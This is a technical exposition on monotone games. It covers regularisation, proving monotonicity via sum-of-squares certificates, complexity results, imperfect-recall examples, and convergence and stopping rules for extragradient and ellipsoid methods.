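The penalty can pull strategies towards points other than zero. Sakos regularises rock-paper-scissors by penalising the squared length of the whole probability vector, which is smallest when all actions are equally likely. The equilibrium of that game already gives the actions equal probabilities, so it doesn't move. The same penalty on the vector (p_i, 1 − p_i) would leave the equilibrium of matching pennies at (1/2, 1/2). More generally, subtracting (τ/2)|x_i − c_i|² gives the same modulus for any centre c_i.

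When a monotone game has many equilibria, regularisation also selects one. Let x* be any equilibrium of the original game and x′ the equilibrium of the regularised game. Adding the variational inequality for x′ to the Minty inequality for x* gives x′·(x* − x′) ≥ 0. Hence |x′|² ≤ x′·x* ≤ |x′||x*|, so x′ is never longer than x*. As τ shrinks to zero, x′ therefore approaches the shortest equilibrium. In the earlier example with F = (x_1 + x_2, x_1 + x_2) on [−1, 1], every profile with x_1 + x_2 = 0 is an equilibrium. The regularised game has its equilibrium at (0, 0) for every τ.

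For a given τ, though, x′ may still be far from every equilibrium of the original game. Suppose a single player chooses x in [0, 1] and receives 0.001x, so the best choice is 1. With τ = 0.1, the regularised payoff is 0.001x − 0.05x², which is largest at x′ = 0.01. The player could gain only 0.00099 in the original game by moving from x′ to the equilibrium, but the distance between them is 0.99. Strong monotonicity with modulus τ can be used to bound the distance to x′, but the bound on the error from regularising limits only the players' possible gains in the original game. In this example, x′ equals the original equilibrium only when τ is at most 0.001.

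A large enough penalty makes even a non-monotone game strongly monotone, but the bound on each player's gain may then be too large to be useful. In the common-interest game where both players receive x_1x_2, the symmetric part of the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of −1, so τ must exceed 1 to make the game strongly monotone. The bound then exceeds 0.5, while the game's payoffs range only from 0 to 1. The penalized game's only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both players receive 0 in the original game, although each would receive 1 at the other original equilibrium, (1, 1).

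## Can a computer prove that a game is monotone?

The distance bounds for strongly monotone games need a proven lower bound on the modulus μ, and many algorithms have guarantees only for monotone games. For quadratic payoffs the Jacobian J is constant, so the smallest eigenvalue of its symmetric part determines whether the game is monotone and, if positive, provides a lower bound on μ. For other payoffs J varies with the strategy profile, so the Jacobian condition must be checked at infinitely many profiles.

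Suppose, for example, that the firms in the duopoly produce more cheaply at larger scale, and that each saves 0.01q_i³ in costs. The payoffs become

u_i = q_i(9 − q_1 − q_2) + 0.01q_i³,

and the Jacobian is

J(q) = [[2 − 0.06q_1, 1], [1, 2 − 0.06q_2]].

The diagonal entries fall from 2 to 1.46 as outputs rise from 0 to 9, so a proof of monotonicity has to cover every pair of outputs in that range.

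### Quick sufficient tests

A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue if it is diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Gershgorin's theorem also implies that the smallest eigenvalue is at least the smallest difference between a diagonal entry and that sum. In the duopoly with scale economies, this difference is never below 1.46 − 1 = 0.46, so the game is strongly monotone with modulus at least 0.46.

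The test can fail for games that are strongly monotone. If four firms share the original market, each diagonal entry of J is 2 and the other entries in its row add up to 3. Yet the eigenvalues are 5 and 1, so the modulus is still 1. Tests that use more of a game's structure can do better. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) gives conditions for games in which each player responds to an aggregate of their neighbours' strategies. The conditions combine the network with how strongly the player's own strategy and the neighbours' aggregate each affect the player's marginal cost.

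Another approach is to build the game so that it must be monotone, for example by adding a game with a concave potential to a network of pairwise zero-sum games. Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026) prove in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* that every monotone quadratic game is such a sum, apart from terms that do not affect anyone's incentives. They also prove that an operator whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere must have a constant Jacobian.

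That second result implies that the only monotone finite games are networks of pairwise zero-sum games, again apart from terms that do not affect incentives. In a finite game, d·Jd is zero in every direction d that changes only one player's mixed strategy, so the symmetric part of J has zeros in each player's own block. If the game is monotone, the symmetric part also has no negative eigenvalue, so the entries linking different players must be zero too. J is therefore skew-symmetric at every profile and hence constant, which makes the game such a network.

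### Why sampling cannot prove monotonicity

Bemporad and Tatarenko also give a monotone game that does not split. A version with an adjustable strength a has payoffs

u_1 = −x_1²/2 − a·x_1 sin x_2 and u_2 = −x_2²/2 + a·x_2 sin x_1.

The smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J is 1 − (a/2)|cos x_2 − cos x_1|. Two cosines differ by at most 2, so at a = 1, the case in their paper, the eigenvalue is never negative and the game is monotone.

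Now let a = 1.01 and let both players choose numbers between 0 and π. The eigenvalue is −0.01 at (0, π) and (π, 0), so the game isn't monotone. But the eigenvalue is negative only near those two corners, in about 0.6 per cent of the strategy set, and a test of 100 random profiles will miss both regions slightly more than half the time. Sampling can therefore refute monotonicity but can't prove it, however many profiles are tested. For the same reason, Bemporad and Tatarenko warn that a game fitted to data may not be monotone even if the fitting penalizes violations at sampled points.

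Samples can support a proof if there is also a bound on how fast J can change between them. A fine enough grid then covers every profile, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of strategy coordinates. Ten values for each of 20 coordinates give 10²⁰ points.

If payoffs have degree at most three and the strategies form a box, it is enough to check J at the corners of the box. The entries of J are then linear in the profile, so J at any profile is a weighted average of its values at the corners. In the duopoly with scale economies, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 at (0, 0), 0.69 at (9, 0) and (0, 9), and 0.46 at (9, 9), so the modulus is exactly 0.46. However, a box with 30 coordinates has more than a billion corners to check.

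### Why no fast test works for every game

Leon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a polynomial game is monotone, or whether it is concave, is strongly NP-hard when some player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own strategy. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in the payoffs are small.

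The proof reduces checking whether a polynomial is concave to checking whether a game is monotone. Suppose two players each control some of the variables of a polynomial p on a box, and both receive p as their payoff. Then F = −∇p, so the game is monotone exactly when p is concave. Because checking concavity is hard, so is checking monotonicity, even when both players have the same payoff.

Ahmadi and Hall (2018) show that testing p is hard in *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box*. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph's nodes can be divided into two groups with at least k edges between them. From the graph they build a matrix whose entries are linear in a vector x, which has one coordinate for each node and ranges over the box where every coordinate is between −1 and 1. The matrix has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in the box exactly when a certain convex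 function of x stays below a threshold. A convex function on a box is largest at a corner. Each corner assigns 1 or −1 to every node, which divides the nodes into two groups, and the function is larger when more edges run between them. Ahmadi and Hall then add variables to obtain a cubic polynomial that is convex exactly when no division reaches k edges.

If a cubic is not convex on a box, a quick check at one of the box's corners will prove it, but finding that corner may take a long search. Ahmadi and Hall point out that widely used optimisation software therefore detects convexity only for quadratics and functions with special structure, or relies on tests that can be inconclusive.

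Asking for a stronger property does not make the problem easier in general. Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues (2010), in *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems*, show that strict and strong convexity are also strongly NP-hard to decide for polynomials of degree four on the whole space. The existence of a Minty solution is a weaker requirement, but it is also hard to decide.

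### Sums of squares as proofs

These results rule out a fast method that works for all games, but a computer can still find proofs for many individual games. The method of Leon and colleagues starts from d·J(x)d. If payoffs are polynomials, this is a polynomial in the profile x and the direction d, and the game is monotone exactly when the polynomial is non-negative for every x in X and every d of length 1.

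A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative. The constraints on the strategies help as well: if g(x) ≥ 0 throughout X, then g(x) times a square is also non-negative there. For the duopoly with scale economies, write d = (a, b). Then

d·J(q)d = 0.46(a² + b²) + (a + b)² + 0.06(9 − q_1)a² + 0.06(9 − q_2)b².

Every term on the right is non-negative when outputs are at most 9. Since a² + b² = 1, the expression is at least 0.46. This one identity covers all the profiles, and anyone can verify it by multiplying out.

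To find such identities automatically, the method looks for the smallest number λ for which

λ + d·J(x)d = σ_0 + the sum over j of g_j σ_j + terms that vanish on the domain.

Here each σ is a sum of squares, the polynomials g_j are the constraints that define X, and the terms that vanish include multiples of 1 − |d|². In the duopoly, λ is −0.46.

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals m·Qm, where m is a list of monomials (products of powers of the variables) and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients in the identity gives linear equations in λ and the entries of the matrices Q. Minimising λ under these conditions is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that solvers can handle to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

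The polynomials σ could have any degree, so the programme needs a cap on the degree. Each cap defines a level ℓ of a hierarchy. Raising the cap allows more identities, so the smallest λ can only fall or stay the same. If the smallest λ at some level is v, the identity proves that every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J is at least −v throughout X.

If v is negative, the game is strongly monotone with modulus μ at least −v, which gives the lower bound on μ that the distance bounds require. If v is zero, the game is monotone, but it may or may not be strongly monotone. In matching pennies, d·Jd is zero everywhere, so the value is zero at every level and no modulus exists. In another game with v = 0, a higher level might still produce a negative value. Solvers work with rounded numbers, so a reported value of zero needs an exact check before it counts as a proof.

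If v is positive, the game may still be monotone, with a proof that needs polynomials of higher degree. To refute monotonicity, a checker needs a profile and a direction d for which d·Jd is negative, and the solver sometimes provides them. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) describes a condition on the ranks of matrices in the dual programme. When the condition holds, the level's value is exact, and one can extract a point that attains it.

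A small positive v is also useful because Tikhonov regularisation with τ = v makes the game monotone. If v = 0.01 and each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 0.005 in the original game by deviating from an equilibrium of the regularised one.

Leon and colleagues prove that the values converge to the exact bound as the level rises, under a technical condition on how the constraints describe X. The condition always holds if the constraints include an explicit bound on |x|². A strongly monotone polynomial game therefore gets a negative value at some finite level. Leon and colleagues also prove that, for any given degree of at least two, almost every monotone polynomial game has a certificate at a finite level. This is because the monotone games form a convex set in the space of payoff coefficients, and those that aren't strongly monotone lie on its boundary,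 which has zero volume.

Neither result bounds the level that may be needed. "Almost every" also leaves out some important games. A finite game in which some player has more than one action cannot have a positive modulus, so all monotone games of this kind lie on that boundary. The skew-symmetry argument covers them instead.

### Games with forgetful players

Polynomial payoffs arise naturally in games with imperfect recall, where players forget some of what they have seen or done. The standard example is the absent-minded driver. A driver passes two exits that look the same and cannot remember whether one has already gone by. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. The driver can only choose one probability x of continuing and use it at each exit, so the expected payoff is

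u(x) = x² + 4x(1 − x) = −3x² + 4x.

Here F(x) = 6x − 4 and J = 6. At level 2, Leon and colleagues obtain a value of about −6, which proves that the problem is strongly monotone with modulus 6 and has a single solution, x = 2/3. The payoff is quadratic, so a hand calculation confirms the solver's result.

A game with imperfect recall may have no equilibrium at all if players must randomise separately at each decision. In an example that Philipp Wichardt published in 2008, player 1 chooses left or right twice, forgetting the first choice before making the second. If the choices differ, player 1 loses 5 points to player 2. If they agree, the two players in effect play a round of matching pennies for one point. Let x_1 and x_2 be player 1's probabilities of choosing left and y player 2's probability of choosing right. Then

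u_1 = 1 − 2y − 6x_1 − 6x_2 + 2x_1y + 2x_2y + 10x_1x_2,

and player 2's payoff is the negative of this.

Whatever player 2 does, player 1's best reply is to choose the same side both times with certainty, because randomising each choice separately risks a mismatch. Player 2 can then win the point for sure, so player 1 would want to switch sides. If player 1 had a working memory, they could toss one coin and follow the result both times.

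Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is hard in general. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that, even for two-player zero-sum games, it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. But a certificate that a particular game is concave proves that it has an equilibrium, since all concave games do. To look for such a certificate, the method uses each player's own block of J instead of the whole matrix.

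For Wichardt's game, the value at level 2 is about 10. The symmetric part of J has eigenvalues 10, 0 and −10, so this time the positive value does reflect a failure of monotonicity. Leon and colleagues then search for the nearest game with a certificate. The payoff coefficients enter d·J(x)d linearly, so the programme can treat them as unknowns and still be semidefinite. It measures distance by the largest change in any coefficient. With the further requirements that the game stay zero-sum and keep its information structure, the result is

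u_1 = −9 − 12y − 16x_1 − 16x_2 − 8x_1y − 8x_2y,

at distance 10. No certified game of this kind can be closer, because a zero-sum game with these terms is monotone only if the coefficient of x_1x_2 is zero.

But the nearest monotone game is not unique, and the solver's version changes more than necessary. Deleting only the term 10x_1x_2 also gives a monotone game at distance 10. The solver also lowers every other coefficient by 10, which reduces player 1's payoff when all three probabilities are 1 from 1 to −69, although payoffs in the original game lie between −5 and 1.

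The replacement also fails to give a good approximate equilibrium of the original game. In the replacement's only equilibrium, both players always choose right. With these strategies in the original game, player 1 loses a point and could win one by choosing left both times, a gain of 2. If player 1 always chooses left and player 2 tosses a fair coin, the total deviation gain is only 1.

A replacement game is more useful to someone still designing a model. Leon and colleagues suggest that an economist modelling a market could search only among games with certificates, so that the model is sure to have an equilibrium and perhaps a unique one. Bemporad and Tatarenko fit monotone games to samples of players' costs or best replies, without assuming that the true game is monotone. They then compare the fitted game's equilibrium with the real players' best replies to it. This check would have exposed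 the poor fit in Wichardt's game.

### How large a game the method can handle

Leon and colleagues ran their examples on a laptop. The solver took about 0.05 seconds to certify a two-player game with four strategy variables and payoffs of degree four, with a value of −1. It took about 0.009 seconds for a zero-sum game of degree five with one variable per player. A game of degree eight with random coefficients took 37.5 seconds, although it also had only four strategy variables.

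The computation grows quickly because the matrices Q have a row for every monomial. There are 495 monomials of degree at most four in 8 variables and 10,626 in 20. The direction d also adds one variable per strategy coordinate, although it enters J's quadratic form only to the second degree. Leon and colleagues cite a rough limit of a dozen variables for standard methods at degree four or six.

Zheng and colleagues measured similar growth when they used sums of squares to find the best strategy in one-player games with imperfect recall. With degree-four payoffs and three actions per decision, the average time rose from 0.018 seconds for two separate decisions to more than 2,600 seconds for nine.

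Newer methods try to shrink the programme. In *Neural Sum-of-Squares* (2025), a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, predicts which monomials a proof will need. If the prediction is wrong, the algorithm adds monomials until it finds a proof or has tried all the candidates, so a wrong prediction slows the algorithm but does not affect correctness. The tests included polynomials with up to 100 variables. *Practical Semialgebraic Optimization via Sparse Sample-Based Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026), by a different Rosen from the one who proved the uniqueness theorem, builds smaller programmes by using the values of polynomials at sample points and the fact that many variables never interact directly. On a laptop, this method aligned two sets of three-dimensional points, with 1,600 candidate matches between them, in under 49 seconds. Games in which each player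 interacts with only a few others have the same kind of sparsity, so the method may suit them too.

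## Which algorithms find an equilibrium of a monotone game, and how do they know when to stop?

In the projected gradient algorithm, the players repeatedly apply the map T(x) = P(x − αF(x)) from the existence proof, with α as the step size. If the step is too long, the algorithm can fail even in a strongly monotone game, as it did for the firms that alternated forever between (0, 0) and (9, 9). If the step is short enough, it always converges to the equilibrium in strongly monotone games with Lipschitz operators. Games that are monotone but not strongly monotone need a better algorithm.

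### Projected gradient steps

Suppose F has modulus μ and is L-Lipschitz, so that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y in X. Then one step from x to x⁺ = T(x) gives

|x⁺ − x*|² ≤ (1 − 2αμ + α²L²)|x − x*|².

For the proof, recall that x* is a fixed point of T and that projection never moves two points further apart. The left side is therefore at most

|x − x*|² − 2α(F(x) − F(x*))·(x − x*) + α²|F(x) − F(x*)|².

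The product in the middle is at least μ|x − x*|² by strong monotonicity, and the last term is at most α²L²|x − x*|² by the Lipschitz condition. Sakos credits the result to a 1960 report by E. H. Zarantonello.

The factor is below 1 when α lies strictly between 0 and 2μ/L², and it is smallest at α = μ/L², where it equals 1 − μ²/L². In the duopoly, μ = 1 and L = 3, the larger eigenvalue of J, so the best choice is α = 1/9 and the factor is 1 − 2/9 + 1/9 = 8/9. Starting from (0, 0), the firms move to (1, 1), then (1.67, 1.67), then (2.11, 2.11). Their squared distance from (3, 3) falls to 4/9 of its previous value at each step, much faster than the bound of 8/9 guarantees, because they move along the eigenvector of J with eigenvalue 3. In the slowest direction, where one firm expands as the other contracts, the factor is 64/81, which is still below 8/9.

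The permitted range of α is also narrower than necessary for the duopoly. At α = 1/2 the formula gives 2.25, which doesn't guarantee convergence, but the distance in the duopoly halves at every step while the projection is inactive. The range is narrower because the formula also covers operators that rotate, which the duopoly's operator doesn't do.

### Why gradient steps fail in matching pennies

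The operator of matching pennies is a pure rotation, up to scale. If a = p_1 − 1/2 and b = p_2 − 1/2 are the deviations of the players' probabilities from 1/2, a gradient step takes (a, b) to (a + 4αb, b − 4αa). This multiplies the squared distance a² + b² by 1 + 16α², which is exactly the factor given by the formula above with μ = 0 and L = 4.

With α = 0.1, the players go from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.46), (0.584, 0.42) and (0.552, 0.386). Player 2 shows tails more often because player 1 favours heads, and player 1 then shows heads less often to match player 2, but each reacts to the other's previous strategy. The spiral reaches the edge of the square of strategies at step 24, and the players then circle along the edge. A smaller α slows the spiral but does not stop it, since 1 + 16α² exceeds 1 for every positive α.

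The repair is to use the slope at the point where the step ends:

x⁺ = P(x − αF(x⁺)).

In matching pennies, this update divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + 16α² at each step instead of multiplying by it. The method, called the proximal point algorithm, converges in every monotone game. But x⁺ appears on both sides of the update, so each step requires solving another variational inequality.

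The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich proposed in 1976, replaces the unknown endpoint with a guess. It takes an ordinary gradient step to a look-ahead point y, evaluates F there, and then goes back to x and steps along that slope instead:

y = P(x − αF(x)), x⁺ = P(x − αF(y)).

From (0.6, 0.5) with α = 0.1, the look-ahead point is (0.6, 0.46) and the new point is (0.584, 0.46), which is closer to the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 16α² + 256α⁴, or 0.8656 at this α. Nemirovski (2004) explains why one guess is enough in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities*. With a suitable α, repeating the guess would converge quickly to the proximal point, but two evaluations of F are enough to give the inequality that the convergence proof needs. A related method, which L. D. Popov published in 1980, needs only one new evaluation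 per step because it reuses the slope from the previous look-ahead.

The look-ahead also helps in strongly monotone games when μ is small compared with L. Projected gradient then needs a number of steps proportional to (L/μ)². For unconstrained problems, *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) proves that an extragradient step with α ≤ 1/(4L) multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − αμ/2, so a number of steps proportional to L/μ is enough. In matching pennies regularised with τ = 0.1, for example, μ is 0.1 and L is just over 4. Away from the edges, projected gradient at its best step size takes about 7,400 steps to cut the distance by a factor of ten. Extragradient with α = 1/(4L) is guaranteed to do the same in about 740 steps and actually takes 62.

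### The average of the points

For games that are only monotone, the simplest guarantee concerns the average of the look-ahead points. It rests on one inequality. If α ≤ 1/L, then for every u in X,

αF(y)·(y − u) ≤ ½|x − u|² − ½|x⁺ − u|².

Nemirovski proves a more general version, which allows other measures of distance and uses a step of 1/(√2·L). With ordinary distance the proof is short. Because x⁺ is the projection of x − αF(y),

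αF(y)·(x⁺ − u) ≤ (x − x⁺)·(x⁺ − u) = ½(|x − u|² − |x⁺ − u|² − |x − x⁺|²).

Because y is the projection of x − αF(x), and x⁺ is a point of X,

αF(x)·(y − x⁺) ≤ (x − y)·(y − x⁺) = ½(|x − x⁺|² − |x − y|² − |y − x⁺|²).

Adding the two inequalities, and then adding α(F(y) − F(x))·(y − x⁺) to both sides, makes the left side αF(y)·(y − u). The added term is at most αL|x − y||y − x⁺|. When αL ≤ 1, this is at most ½|x − y|² + ½|y − x⁺|², so the negative terms on the right offset it.

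Now sum over k steps. The right sides telescope, leaving at most ½|x_0 − u|², where x_0 is the starting point. With D for the diameter of X and α = 1/L, dividing by αk gives

(1/k) × the sum over t of F(y_t)·(y_t − u) ≤ LD²/(2k) for every u in X.

The next step is the first to use monotonicity, which gives F(u)·(y_t − u) ≤ F(y_t)·(y_t − u). The average ȳ of the look-ahead points then satisfies F(u)·(ȳ − u) ≤ LD²/(2k) for every u, so its Minty gap is at most LD²/(2k). Korpelevich had proved that the method's iterates converge, but did not give a rate. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) notes that the 1/k rate matches a known lower bound.

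The average of an algorithm's points can converge even when the points themselves do not. In matching pennies with step size α = 1/L = 1/4, the extragradient method moves from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6) and back to the start. The look-ahead points also cycle, through (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6). The average of the first k look-ahead points has a total deviation gain of at most 0.4/k, and it is exactly the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) whenever k is a multiple of 4.

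### The last point

An average of the points an algorithm computes may be enough for someone who only wants to find an equilibrium. The last point matters more for players who learn by playing, because it is what they actually play. Averaging can also spoil useful structure, such as the sparsity of a solution with few non-zero entries (Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2026, *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*).

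With α strictly below 1/L, the extragradient method's last point converges. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved in 2022 that its tangent residual falls on the order of 1/√k for constrained problems. Later work sharpened this to o(1/√k), so √k times the error tends to zero. Upadhyaya, Latafat and Giselsson (2025) prove this in *A Lyapunov analysis of Korpelevich's extragradient method with fast and flexible extensions*, using a single quantity that bounds several measures of error at once. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan show that a certain residual never increases and that its squares have a finite sum. A non-increasing sequence of positive numbers with a finite sum must shrink faster than 1/k, so the squares do too, and the residual shrinks faster than 1/√k.

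This does not contradict a 2020 lower bound of order 1/√k, because o(1/√k) describes one fixed game as k grows, while the lower bound may use a different game for each k. According to *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026), the lower bound also covers only stationary linear methods, which apply the same linear update at every step.

Anchoring escapes that class by changing the update over time. Each step is pulled back towards the starting point x_0, with a weight that fades. Without constraints, an anchored extragradient step is

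w = x_0/(k+1) + (k/(k+1))(x_k − αF(x_k)),

x_{k+1} = x_0/(k+1) + (k/(k+1))x_k − αF(w).

The anchor's pull acts like Tikhonov regularisation with a strength that decreases to zero. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, describe how the anchor and the look-ahead combine. Plain gradient steps can diverge. Adding either the look-ahead or the anchor gives order 1/√k in the tangent residual, and adding both gives order 1/k, the best possible order for methods that use only values of F. Jiang and Yoon (2026), in *Anchored Extra-Proximal Methods*, recover the explicit bound 2L|x_0 − x*|/k for α = 1/L.

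The distances to equilibrium in matching pennies, starting from (0.6, 0.5), show the difference:

| Steps | Gradient, α = 0.1 | Extragradient, α = 0.1 | Extragradient, α = 1/4 | Anchored extragradient, α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.156 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.210 | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 18 | 0.380 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

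In the last column the distance is exactly 0.2/k, so the bound of Jiang and Yoon holds with equality at these steps. The plain extragradient method with α = 0.1 shrinks the distance by a constant factor at each step. It eventually overtakes the method in the last column, so a method with an optimal worst-case rate is not always the fastest on a particular game.

Methods that use second derivatives of the payoffs can converge faster. In each step, Jiang and Yoon replace F with its linear approximation at the look-ahead point and search for the step size. The approximation improves as the steps get shorter, which permits a larger α, and the tangent residual falls at a rate of order 1/k^(5/2). They prove that no deterministic method with the same information can improve on this rate by more than the logarithmic factor that the search adds.

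All of these bounds are on the tangent residual, so multiplying them by D bounds the gap G and hence the players' gains. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) directly bounds the total deviation gain of the last point for networks of zero-sum games with up to d actions per player. Its bound is of order (ln d)/k, whereas earlier bounds grew as a power of d.

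Each player runs a standard learning rule in private but plays the running average of the strategies the rule has proposed. The rule requires the payoff each action would have earned against the other players' latest proposals, which nobody played. Because payoffs are linear in the opponents' joint strategy, the player can recover these payoffs in round k by taking k times the latest observed payoffs minus k − 1 times the previous ones.

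The guarantee holds at every step. Cai and colleagues stress that a guarantee at only one step k would mean little, because an algorithm could run for k − 1 steps and then output the average of its earlier points at step k, and that average would count as the last point.

### Rates and stopping rules

A convergence rate can serve as a stopping rule only if its constants are known. The bound 2L|x_0 − x*|/k depends on L and on the distance from x_0 to the unknown equilibrium x*. The diameter of X can replace that distance, but L has to hold across the whole strategy set. Underestimating L invalidates the guarantee, while overestimating it leads to unnecessary steps. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan choose α without knowing L, by measuring how much F changed between recent points, and they keep the o(1/√k) rate. But that rate has no explicit constant, so it can't serve as a stopping rule.

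An algorithm can use a bound computed at the current point to decide when to stop. In the duopoly with α = 1/9, suppose the firms start at (0, 0) and want to be within 0.01 of the equilibrium. They get that close after 15 steps, and they can prove it at step 18 if they compute the regularised gap as they go, with μ = 1. The factor 8/9 guarantees it only after 103 steps, even if they know their initial distance from the equilibrium. The gap G is enough to certify only that no player can gain more than some ε, and it requires neither μ nor L. The rate is still useful because it shows in advance that the test will be passed.

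G has its own weakness when a payoff has a kink. Take the earlier example of a player who receives −|x| on [−1, 1]. At x = 0.01, F = 1 and the gap is 1.01. At x = −0.01 it is again 1.01. The gap stays above 1 however close the player gets to the best choice, 0. But the two slopes together contain a proof that their midpoint is nearly optimal. For every u in X,

½·(−1)·(−0.01 − u) + ½·(1)·(0.01 − u) = 0.01.

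The terms in u cancel, so the average of the two points, x = 0, is within 0.01 of optimal, as the next proof shows.

### Accuracy certificates

Nemirovski and colleagues turned this idea into a general method of proof. They assume that X lies inside a simple set B, such as a box or a ball, over which linear functions are easy to minimise. The algorithm learns about the problem only by asking about individual points, and it keeps a record of each point x_t with a vector e_t:

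- If x_t is in the interior of X, then e_t = F(x_t).
- Otherwise, e_t is a separator, a non-zero vector with e_t·(x_t − u) ≥ 0 for every u in X. If a point violates a linear constraint, for example, the constraint's coefficients provide one.

An accuracy certificate assigns a weight w_t ≥ 0 to every point in the record, such that the weights on the interior points add up to 1. Its residual is

the maximum over u in B of the sum over t of w_t e_t·(x_t − u),

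and the approximate solution x̄ is the sum of w_t x_t over the interior points. To verify a certificate, a checker adds up the vectors w_t e_t and the numbers w_t e_t·x_t, and then minimises one linear function over B. The checker doesn't need to know which algorithm produced the record, or any Lipschitz constant.

In a convex Nash problem, the total deviation gain at x̄ is at most the residual. To prove this, take any profile y in X. The terms from separators are non-negative at u = y, so dropping them gives

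residual ≥ the sum over interior t of w_t F(x_t)·(x_t − y).

Each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, so the tangent bound applies at every x_t, and the right side is at least

the sum over t and i of w_t[u_i(y_i; x_t) − u_i(x_t)].

Each payoff is convex in the other players' strategies. Averaging u_i(y_i; x_t) over t therefore gives at least u_i(y_i; x̄). The sum of the payoffs is concave, so averaging it over t gives at most its value at x̄. Together these give

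residual ≥ the sum over i of [u_i(y_i; x̄) − u_i(x̄)],

and maximising over y turns the right side into the total deviation gain. The proof uses each of the three conditions for a convex Nash problem once.

Other monotone games may fail the second or third condition. In those games, the residual still bounds the Minty gap of x̄, by the monotonicity step from the extragradient proof. If F is bounded, the logarithmic bound then converts the Minty gap into a bound on gains.

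For example, in matching pennies with α = 1/4, the look-ahead points of the extragradient method are (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6), where F equals (0.4, 0.4), (0.4, −0.4), (−0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4), respectively. With weight 1/4 on each point, the vectors F and the products F·x both sum to zero. The residual is therefore zero, which proves that the average (1/2, 1/2) is an exact equilibrium, although each of the four points has a total deviation gain of 0.4.

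By the inequality behind the 1/k bound, equal weights on the look-ahead points form a certificate with a residual of at most LD²/(2k). For the duopoly, this bound is 243/k, but the firms can compute the actual residual, which may be far smaller.

In a finite game, when the profiles played are weighted equally, the residual over X is the sum of the players' regrets divided by the number of rounds. A player's regret, a term from learning theory, is how much more the player would have earned over the whole run with the best fixed strategy. Cai and colleagues prove that in zero-sum networks this residual exactly equals the total deviation gain of the average profile.

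Certificates do not always improve on the gap. If F is affine (linear plus a constant), as in both worked games, the residual over X equals G(x̄) plus a term that measures the spread of the points, and that term is non-negative because F is monotone. So if F can be evaluated at x̄, G(x̄) gives a bound at least as good as the residual. Certificates have an advantage when F is not affine, including when it is discontinuous.

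With a single player, an algorithm can return the visited point with the lowest cost instead of the average. A game with several players has no common cost by which to rank the points. Nemirovski and colleagues knew of no way to build an approximate solution of a general convex-concave game from the record of a run except by finding the weights for the average.

### Certificates from the ellipsoid method

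The ellipsoid method, which dates from the 1970s, maintains an ellipsoid that always contains an equilibrium. At each step it queries the centre x_t, obtains e_t, and keeps the half of the ellipsoid whose points u satisfy e_t·(u − x_t) ≤ 0. An equilibrium x* in the ellipsoid is always in this half. The separator guarantees this if x_t is outside X, and the Minty inequality F(x_t)·(x_t − x*) ≥ 0 guarantees it if x_t is inside. The next ellipsoid is the smallest one that contains this half.

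In the duopoly, let the first ellipsoid be the circle through the corners of the strategy square. Its centre is (4.5, 4.5), where F = (4.5, 4.5), so the cut keeps the outputs that add up to at most 9. The next centre happens to be (3, 3), where F is zero, so the method stops with all the weight on that point and a residual of zero.

Usually no centre is an exact solution. The ellipsoid keeps shrinking, but its size alone does not show how good any visited point is, so the traditional method has no stopping rule without further information about the problem. Nemirovski and colleagues construct the certificate from the shape of the final ellipsoid. After many cuts its volume is tiny, so it must be very thin in some direction. Let c be the ellipsoid's centre, and let h be a vector along that thin direction, scaled so that h·u varies by at most 1 as u ranges over the ellipsoid. Because the ellipsoid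 is thin in that direction, h is long.

The ellipsoid is thin only because of the cuts, and convex duality turns this into two identities. For some non-negative numbers a_t and b_t,

h·(u − c) = the sum over t of a_t e_t·(u − x_t), plus a remainder of at most 1,

−h·(u − c) = the sum over t of b_t e_t·(u − x_t), plus a remainder of at most 1,

for every u in the first ellipsoid. When the two are added, h disappears, and

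the sum over t of (a_t + b_t)e_t·(x_t − u) ≤ 2.

Let s be the sum of a_t + b_t over the interior points. Dividing the weights by s gives a certificate with a residual of at most 2/s. As the ellipsoid gets thinner, s must grow. X contains a ball of some radius r, and h·u varies a lot across that ball when h is long. Cuts from outside points remove nothing from X, so they cannot account for this variation, and the interior points must have large weights.

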